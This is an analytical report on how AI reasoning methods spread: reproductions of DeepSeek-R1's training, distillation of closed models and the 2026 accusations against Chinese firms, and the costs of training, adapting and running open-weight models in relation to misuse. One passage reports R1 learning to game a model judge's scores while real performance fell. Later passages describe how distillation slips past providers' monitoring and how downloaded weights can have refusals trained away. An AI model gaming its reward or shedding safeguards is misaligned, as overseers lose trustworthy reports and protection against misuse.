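DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or many of its settings, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a review of attempts to reproduce the model. Other groups had to fill these gaps by experiment. One of the most open projects was Hugging Face's Open-R1. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1's plan to rebuild the whole sequence in public, first by training on R1's outputs, then by using reinforcement learning from a base model, and then by combining the two.

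Zhang and colleagues list 15 reproductions that used reinforcement learning. These six show what the projects worked with:

| Project | Starting weights | Training problems | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | DAPO (variant of GRPO) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | PPO |
| Skywork-OR1 | Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 105,000 | GRPO |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi's own MiMo-7B | 130,000 | GRPO |
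| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO |
| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | REINFORCE++ |

The choice of algorithm mattered less than one might expect, since several groups got good results with the older PPO. The groups also didn't need huge numbers of problems, but they did need the weights of a base model. Of the 15 projects, only Xiaomi's started from a base model that its own developer had pretrained. The others built on weights someone else had published, mostly those of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The speed of these reproductions is therefore evidence about how fast a method spreads among people who can already download a good base model.

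They also reproduced the technique on smaller models. Those in the list had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. A group that applied GRPO to a small Qwen model confirmed that the method worked but did not produce a model as capable as R1.

The groups could find mathematics and coding problems online, but had to prepare them carefully. DAPO, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, rewrote questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without mistakes. Other groups removed proofs and multiple-choice questions. DeepMath-103K, a collection from Tencent, kept a problem only if three separately generated solutions reached the same answer. Several groups then published their cleaned collections, which saved the next group the work.

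*DAPO* appeared in March 2025, two months after R1, and its refinements also became standard. They include discarding groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and allowing probabilities to rise further than they fall. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* used DAPO as its default in May 2026. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* still used plain GRPO as its baseline. Its proposed improvement gained 6 points across five mathematics tests on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The training run took just over 11 hours, so students can now use the method at that scale.

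### Whether copying makes up for less computing power

A developer can know a training method but lack the computing power to use it at full scale. Epoch AI's essay is about whether developers with much less computing power can keep up with the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

Companies short of chips have a strong reason to invent more efficient methods, and DeepSeek's GRPO shows that they can. Epoch AI doubts that this gives them an overall edge in developing methods. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of computing, and richer companies can outbid others for researchers. OpenAI and Google, neither short of chips, developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

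Epoch AI concludes that copying probably doesn't offset a tenfold gap either. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, the company would also have to find out which details matter. Zhipu and MiniMax still use far more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what the leaders had learned.

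Epoch AI's essay uses economics research to roughly estimate the size of the effect. According to one paper it cites, a company's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The company does benefit from other firms' research, but by far less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI admits the comparison is loose, since market value and computing power are different things.

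Closed developers also read what open ones publish and can adopt anything that works, while keeping their own improvements private. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that closed developers frequently take up techniques from open-weight models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research. Open weights add to this exchange by giving researchers everywhere the same model to experiment on. Lambert recalls that when Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight model, scientists in both America and China studied it and their findings influenced later models. Qwen has since taken over that role. If closed and open developers gain equally from an idea, the gap between them stays the same.

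Reasoning models are the main exception. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. The essay accepts that another such breakthrough could again let a smaller company catch up.

Its main question is whether such companies can compete at the frontier, but an open-weight developer that never catches up can still give attackers a capability a few months after a closed laboratory had it. The formula for extra harm includes the months until someone publishes a model of equivalent strength, even if the leaders have moved on by then. Epoch AI's argument does suggest that this delay won't shrink to zero, because each copy needs its own experiments and training run.

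### What spreads more slowly

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key ingredients for reasoning were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. They don't list the algorithm, GRPO, whose formula can be read in a minute. Even with a paper describing the other ingredients, readers would still have to do the work of assembling them.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) observes that few details of R1's training data are public and that DeepSeek probably filtered it heavily, so some of the model's humanlike reasoning may come from the selection of examples rather than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's fuller account of its method shows how much effort went into preparing the data. It collected 5,151 programming problems from one competition website and 2,504 from another. Neither site published its test cases, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones, then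 discarded any test that a correct program failed and kept tests that caught faulty programs.

Skills beyond mathematics and programming contests need training environments, which are practice tasks with built-in scoring. A maths question needs only a known answer, but a model learning to repair real software needs the software itself, a computer to run it on and tests that may take minutes. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning of this kind for R1 because the testing was slow, and R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Lambert finds that open developers generally lack post-training recipes as good as those of the best laboratories, especially for specialised work that academic tests don't cover.

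The spread of this training method affects some kinds of misuse more than others. A developer who builds enough exercises in attacking practice computers can apply the published method to hacking, because a program can check whether each attack succeeded. The method is much less useful for laboratory procedures, because no program can easily check whether they would work.

Large-scale reinforcement learning also needs its own infrastructure. Many copies of the model write answers at once, some tens of thousands of tokens long. Other programs score the finished answers, and the chips that update the weights should sit idle as little as possible. DeepSeek built separate systems for each of these jobs and for moving models in and out of memory between them. This know-how is spreading faster than the data because companies now give some of it away as software. ByteDance and its partners released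 the DAPO training system as open source, and Moonshot AI published training software with Kimi K3.

Knowledge of what failed may be the hardest to obtain, since papers mostly report what worked. *DeepSeek-R1* is unusually informative about failures. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful R1's answers were, R1 learned to get higher scores from the judge while its performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It also found that the training algorithm PPO does much worse than GRPO with the default setting in most open-source software, but nearly as well with another. A team that didn't know this could waste weeks on PPO or wrongly reject it. In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues listed the training settings among the things DeepSeek had not disclosed, and DeepSeek did not give many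 of them until the version in *Nature* that September.

### Whether secrecy helps

OpenAI published PPO in full in 2017 and withheld the recipe for o1 in 2024. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, the time that open-weight models needed to match the first closed model of a new type has roughly halved with each of the last two generations. This suggests that withholding a recipe doesn't hold competitors back for long, but it doesn't show that secrecy has no effect. Open developers also have more money than they did and can train on the outputs of closed models, so they might have caught up even sooner without the secrecy.

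Between September and December 2024, before DeepSeek described how it trained R1, academic groups had no published method to follow and tried various designs. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review from that December, describes several, including one project that had only published a collection of long worked answers from an unknown source. Within about 100 days of DeepSeek's description, Zhang and colleagues could list 15 reproductions. R1's weights were also public by then, but they can't fully explain the reproductions, because ten of the 15 started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models rather than ones trained on R1's outputs.

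Withholding a recipe seems to slow small groups a good deal and well-funded laboratories much less. DeepSeek released a comparable model only four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so OpenAI's real lead was longer. Once a well-funded laboratory publishes the method it worked out, small groups no longer have to guess it.

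## Training on a closed model's outputs

Even if a company keeps its training method secret, other developers can train their own models on the answers its model sells, a practice called distillation. The developer of the weaker model (the student) doesn't need to know how the stronger model (the teacher) was trained.

### How distillation works

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Larger projects follow much the same steps:

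1. Choose prompts in an area where the student is weak. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst. It looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.
2. Collect the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Closed services often hide this reasoning, so some developers try to get the model to write it out again.
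3. Filter the answers. A program can discard wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and another model can score answers that have no single correct form.
4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

The last step works like pretraining, except that the tokens the student learns to predict come from the teacher's answers.

When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, not just from the output it chose. For a language model, that means lowering:

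> −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v), summed over every possible next token v

Suppose a teacher model gives "viral" a 70% probability of being the next word in a diagnosis and "bacterial" 25%. One collected answer contains only one of those words, whereas the full probabilities also show how plausible the other was. Customers of closed models usually get only the text, while anyone with a model's weights can read all the probabilities.

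Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation mainly supplies training data. A developer can use it to shorten or skip some stages of training, but still needs a student model and the chips to train it. Distillation differs from both stealing a model's weights and copying its training method.

The technique is common and mostly uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics regularly train on the outputs of commercial models.

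### What students gain

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published them along with R1. This makes R1 a convenient test case, since scores for both R1 and the smaller models are public. Epoch AI compares R1 with four of the smaller models, all based on Qwen2.5, on three benchmarks. AIME is a high-school math competition that DeepSeek used to test R1, MATH is a set of generally easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

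| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, yet it scored only 7 points lower than R1 on AIME and 3 points lower on MATH. The difference in computing per token is much smaller, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At half a byte per parameter, the student takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good personal computer, while R1 takes up about 335 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models beat the ordinary chat versions of the same models, so the scores don't just reflect what Qwen could already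 do.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. If a closed model's outputs cost $10 per million tokens, a developer could buy that many for $40,000.

It is harder to say how much computing this saves. In Epoch AI's comparison, a developer using more pretraining alone would need several times as much computing to reach the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much on MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and human voters preferred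 GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by much more if the developer cares about only one skill. It doubts that the reduction across a broad range reaches tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would effectively have two-fifths as much as the rival.

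### Where distillation falls short

Small students lose a lot on harder material. In the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter student solves 84% of the MATH problems but only 29% of the AIME problems. It scores 34% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. OpenAI's mini models also tend to do worse on questions that require recalling many facts, which a small network has less room to store. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills.

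A good test score may overstate what a student model has learned. If a developer trains it on a closed model's answers to problems that resemble a popular test, it can improve on that test but hardly at all elsewhere. MATH and AIME are natural targets because their answers are easy to check.

A better teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student either. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded shortly after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert and Brand say the best public collection of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried replacing its answers with those of newer models but didn't get the improvement they expected, possibly because the students' earlier training suits one teacher's style better than another's. Lambert says he doesn't know whether training an Olmo model on reasoning from Claude or Gemini would make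 it any smarter.

Finally, to work as an agent, for example by editing files and running tests until a program works, a model generally needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts as well as imitation. Lambert and Brand think distillation is most useful just before that stage, when a few good examples get the model started in a new area. In earlier generations, fine-tuning on a million attempts by a stronger model might have brought a developer close to the frontier. They think this fine-tuning matters less now because reinforcement learning takes up more of post-training.

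Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argues instead that distillation matters more with reinforcement learning because a strong closed model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert objects that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so sending each one to an outside model would be slow and enormously expensive. A grader adapted to the task might work just as well.

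Some evidence suggests that distillation can help with reinforcement learning without replacing it. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, but it counted only about 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek for all purposes, far too few to grade a whole run of that size. They might have been enough to help train or check a cheaper grader. Anthropic also says that some laboratories used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. This could help because good tasks are among the hardest things for open developers to get.

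### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly connected through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. An accusation against Alibaba followed in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the figures for the Alibaba case.

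| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, in some cases to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

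SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports the export controls on chips that it says distillation undermines. But OpenAI and Google also described distillation by Chinese firms in early 2026. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. The practice was probably widespread, even if some of the counts are wrong.

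In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

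Some details in the advisory don't fit its conclusion well. Its list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They can't have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, but they could have contributed to later updates. The list for Moonshot AI includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone may download and use. The agencies also say that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work, so some of the company's traffic may have had nothing to do with collecting training data.

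China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to the accusation about Kimi K3 in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that the claims lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This timing argument does little to show that distillation didn't help at all, because a developer can start collecting a model's answers on the day it is released. It is a stronger argument that distillation doesn't account for most of the Chinese models' capability.

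After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). AsiaOne reports that in private talks in Chengdu in July, officials had also defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

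Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models, so doing this is most clearly a breach of contract. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) thinks American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines the practice.

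### How much of the narrowed gap it explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

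The counts of exchanges measure how much a company collected, so they can't be used to tell how much its model improved. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is 25 times the amount needed to distil R1 and could well have improved its post-training. DeepSeek made by far the fewest exchanges, yet R1 was the first model to bring a Chinese developer close to the frontier.

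The timing of China's gains doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. SCSP's charts show the American lead over China on an index of more than 50 tests shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns Anthropic describes, and the lead grew during a year when the US agencies say distillation was widespread. However, DeepSeek may have been distilling OpenAI's models in 2024, and the lead might have grown more without distillation. SCSP says such data can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

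A more telling argument, from Lambert and Brand, is that if training on a strong model's outputs were enough to match it, any competent company could match Kimi K3 or GLM that way, and that hasn't happened. American companies building open-weight models have found the Chinese ones hard to beat. Lambert and Brand point to other causes of the Chinese models' strength, including young teams focused on a single model, lower costs, and more chips than before, some of them smuggled or rented abroad. They think distillation gains a developer perhaps a few months in a specific area.

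The best evidence would come from a laboratory training the same base model twice, once on a closed model's outputs and once on an older open-weight model's outputs, and comparing the results. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because the laboratory would have to reveal how it got the closed model's outputs. For now, a gain of a few months in some skills fits the evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

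### How closed models add to the baseline

Even a gain of a few months matters for misuse, because attackers can download an equivalent model sooner. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warns of Chinese models that replicate the cyber skills of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, weeks before it presented GLM-5.3. If the allegation is right, some of the skill in GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download, may have come from a model that OpenAI monitors.

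A student model can become more capable of harm without training on harmful answers. A closed model that refuses to help with attacks won't supply examples of them to copy, but the alleged collection focused on programming, using software tools and finishing long tasks, which are also useful to attackers.

A student model doesn't inherit most of its teacher's safeguards. Monitoring and account bans run on the provider's servers, so training on the teacher's answers can't copy them. The student could learn to refuse if the collected answers included refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to keep those. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to retain its protections, though it doesn't report a test of this. The student's developer can add safeguards of its own. For R1, DeepSeek trained a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or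 unsafe, and used it in reinforcement learning. Once the weights are public, though, users can train the refusals away, whether they came from the teacher or the developer.

This changes how to divide up responsibility for the harm. In the earlier invented example, a new open-weight model leads to 1.6 extra incidents a month among petty criminals. If a second company would publish an equivalent after eight months on its own, or after five by distilling a closed model, distillation cuts the marginal risk of the first company's release from about 13 incidents to 8. The total harm hasn't fallen, because the other five incidents would now happen even if the first company withheld its weights, and they result partly from the closed model's outputs.

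So advocates of open weights have a fair point that closed models also contribute to misuse, but that contribution still depends on someone publishing the distilled model's weights. If the second company kept its distilled model closed, petty criminals would have nothing new to download. They could try distilling a closed model themselves, but they would need a downloaded model to train, some skill at training, and enough answers from a provider that might notice what they were doing.

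Epoch AI points out that closed companies can limit what others learn by reserving their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, expects companies that rely on distillation to struggle as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Either development would slow the next distilled model but would not affect those that people have already downloaded.

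It is easier to train a model on another model's outputs when the other model's weights are open. Users can see all of its reasoning and the probability of every possible next token, and no provider can close their accounts. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, other groups could train small reasoning models on its outputs without disguising their requests. Releasing a large model's weights can also help people who lack the hardware to run it, because someone else may distil it into a smaller model that runs on those people's computers.

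## What a download supplies that a published method does not

Anyone using a published training method still has to train a model, which costs millions of dollars even if nothing goes wrong. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has a trained model and pays only to run it, and perhaps to adapt it first.

### The cost of training, adapting and running

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

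> 4 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁰ chip-seconds
>
> 10¹⁰ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours
>
> 2.8 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek's own figures give nearly the same total. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's 2,048 H800 chips needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens of pretraining. The base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million. DeepSeek later said turning that base model into R1 cost $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025).

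R1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones cost more. A model's size and the length of its training text are enough for a rough estimate, because training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter (one that the model uses for that token):

> operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, so the final run took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed and price as before, that is 4.75 million chip-hours, or $9.5 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final run cost about $13 million by the same method. The model has 49 billion active parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026), and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (2026). Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 104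 billion active parameters. If Moonshot AI used 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, its final run cost about $26 million.

These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for prices between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. They also assume that developers get 15–35% of an H800's top speed during pretraining, whereas the calculation above implies about 40%.

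The bigger omission is everything before the final run. Denain and Wu studied the documents Z.ai and MiniMax filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In about a year, Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development, of which only 12.3% went on final runs of released models. MiniMax spent $141 million, with 22.6% going on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If GLM-5's final run made up a similar share of its cost, Z.ai spent between $42 million and $77 million on computing to produce the model.

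After reports that Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, similarly said that the cost is hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Salaries are another cost. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a team of 50 at $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year.

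Companies that know the method in advance should need to spend less on experiments. Denain and Wu therefore reasoned that companies that copy the leaders should spend a larger share of their money on final training runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's is not much higher than OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

Developers who use published methods still have to pay for the final training run. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses two of Moonshot AI's published designs and a technique from DeepSeek-V3. Its developers still had to train it on about 18 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that cost perhaps $450,000, a low figure because the model has only 3 billion active parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that borrows heavily from published designs.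 Its developers planned for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. That is 860,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 an hour, and B200s generally rent for more.

Adapting released weights is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. DeepSeek published the weights of V3's base model a month before R1, so in principle anyone could have done the further training that turned it into R1. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on that training, about a twentieth of the total for R1. The training used 512 chips, according to heise's *Deepseek-R1: AI training costs less than $300,000* (2025), so at $2 per chip per hour it took about 12 days. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this step cost about $1 million, and judged that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap and fast base model.

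Outsiders can adapt even the largest models soon after release. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, trained a coding agent from Kimi K3 about a month after the weights came out. After fifty steps of reinforcement learning, which took less than a day, the agent matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had needed several days to reach. If they used 128 chips (an invented number) at $5.87 each per hour, a day's rental would have cost about $18,000.

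The work required expert engineers, though. A saved copy of the training state takes up 28 terabytes, and one overlooked detail in copying weights between programs silently corrupted the model's practice answers until the engineers found it. Applied Compute sells this kind of training, so it has a reason to make the work look quick, but it also has a reason to make it look hard, because customers pay it to handle these difficulties.

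Running a model costs even less. Spheron rents a server with eight H200 chips, enough to run a heavily compressed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from $26.56 an hour, or about $19,400 a month. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips, which Feng and Bertoncini say can hold the compressed Kimi K3, costs from $46.96 an hour, or about $34,000 a month.

| What someone does | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
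| Train from a known method | R1, 2025 | $5.6 million, final run only |
| Train from a known method | GLM-5, 2026 | $9.5 million, final run only |
| Train from a known method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | $13 million, final run only |
| Adapt released weights | V3's base model into R1 | $294,000 |
| Run a very large model | Kimi K3, compressed, on a rented server | $34,000 a month |
| Run a small model | one gaming graphics card | under $2,500, once |

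All these sums are tiny next to what the leading companies spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the smaller sums would look large to somebody planning a fraud.

### Who can afford what

A lone novice with a few thousand dollars gets nothing directly from a published method. Released weights let him run a small model on his own computer or pay a hosting company to use a large one. Featherless, one such company, charges $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 generates. He probably can't adapt a model himself, but he may be able to download a copy that someone else has altered.

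A skilled criminal group could pay $19,400 a month for a server out of its takings, and one experienced member could adapt a small or medium-sized model. A rich gang could fund a $294,000 job, but it would be a risky investment. Almost no gang could train a near-frontier model from a published method, because that would take tens of millions of dollars and a large team of specialists working for a year or more. A skilled group therefore gains a lot from a download, and if developers publish only their methods, it has to wait until someone releases the weights.

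A funded organisation, such as a large company or a wealthy extremist movement, could find $9.5 million for a final training run, but would have more trouble carrying it out unnoticed. To complete GLM-5's 4.75 million chip-hours in three months, it would need about 2,200 chips running day and night, and few suppliers rent out that many without wanting to know who the customer is. It could easily adapt released weights on eight chips, which would attract much less attention, so a download still saves it most of the cost and the most conspicuous part of the work.

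Wealthy states can obtain all three. They have the researchers and chips to apply a published method, so a download mainly saves them time. A poorer state, or one that export controls cut off from the best chips, is in a position closer to that of the funded organisation.

Money isn't the only constraint. A patient amateur might learn to adapt a small model over a year of evenings, but he couldn't pretrain GLM-5 however long he worked at it.

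### The largest models need costly hardware

People who think open weights add little to misuse can point out that the novice has no server to run them on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, argues that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. At full precision, GLM-5.3's weights alone take up about 1,500 gigabytes. ApX's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a hardware guide, recommends at least 16 H200 chips, which would cost $53 an hour to rent at Spheron's price.

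This barrier is real and explains why a release may help a gang more than a novice, but people can lower it by using other companies' computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) quotes an analyst, Chan, who says that by publishing weights "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have invested in. Using a hosted model gives up much of the privacy of a download, but a customer who installs the model on a rented bare server keeps more of it, because the server's owner doesn't normally read the model's output.

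Volunteers also make big models smaller. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, found several compressed versions of GLM-5.3 online by 2 September, about a week after its release. People had already downloaded one set more than 74,000 times. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters, and people downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

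Over a longer period, models that run on cheap hardware catch up with earlier frontier models. An August 2025 study by Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. According to a copy of the study kept by Longterm Wiki, a card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) still puts the delay at a year or less.

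The finding rests on four general measures of knowledge, reasoning and user preference. Somala and Emberson warn that developers tune small models to particular tests more often than large ones, so the delay may be somewhat longer for real work. A small model that matches last year's frontier models on science questions may also be worse at long tasks, such as working through a large piece of software.

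Running models on rented hardware is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If that continues, work that now needs a $19,400-a-month server will cost $1,900 to $3,900 a month a year from now. Part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so the trend depends partly on developers continuing to publish such models.

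In the formula for extra harm, expensive hardware therefore mostly changes when each actor benefits. A gang can rent a server and run a new model within a week of its release. A novice may have to wait several months for a small model that performs as well, and by then another company may have published one anyway.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban the accounts behind them, improve its filters and shut the service down. Zhang notes that if the company releases the weights, it loses these powers over every downloaded copy.

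Monitoring can help after an attack as well as during one. If a fraudster uses a closed model, the provider may have records of his requests, payment and internet address, which investigators can later use. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer may never find out about the misuse and so can't learn from it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that hidden marks identifying text or images as AI-generated are hard to enforce, since users can run the model without them.

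A developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights, as it could by banning an account. A licence can forbid misuse, but a developer that can't see its users can enforce it only after somebody else has caught them. According to noze, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, except that it adds a security review for companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue. IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash deployment* (2026) also describes a revenue threshold. The review gives Z.ai some say over only the largest hosts.

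When users discover a new way to trick a closed model, the provider can change the service for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but has to rely on people to switch to it. Most legitimate companies probably will, but a person who downloaded the model because its safeguards were weak will keep the old one.

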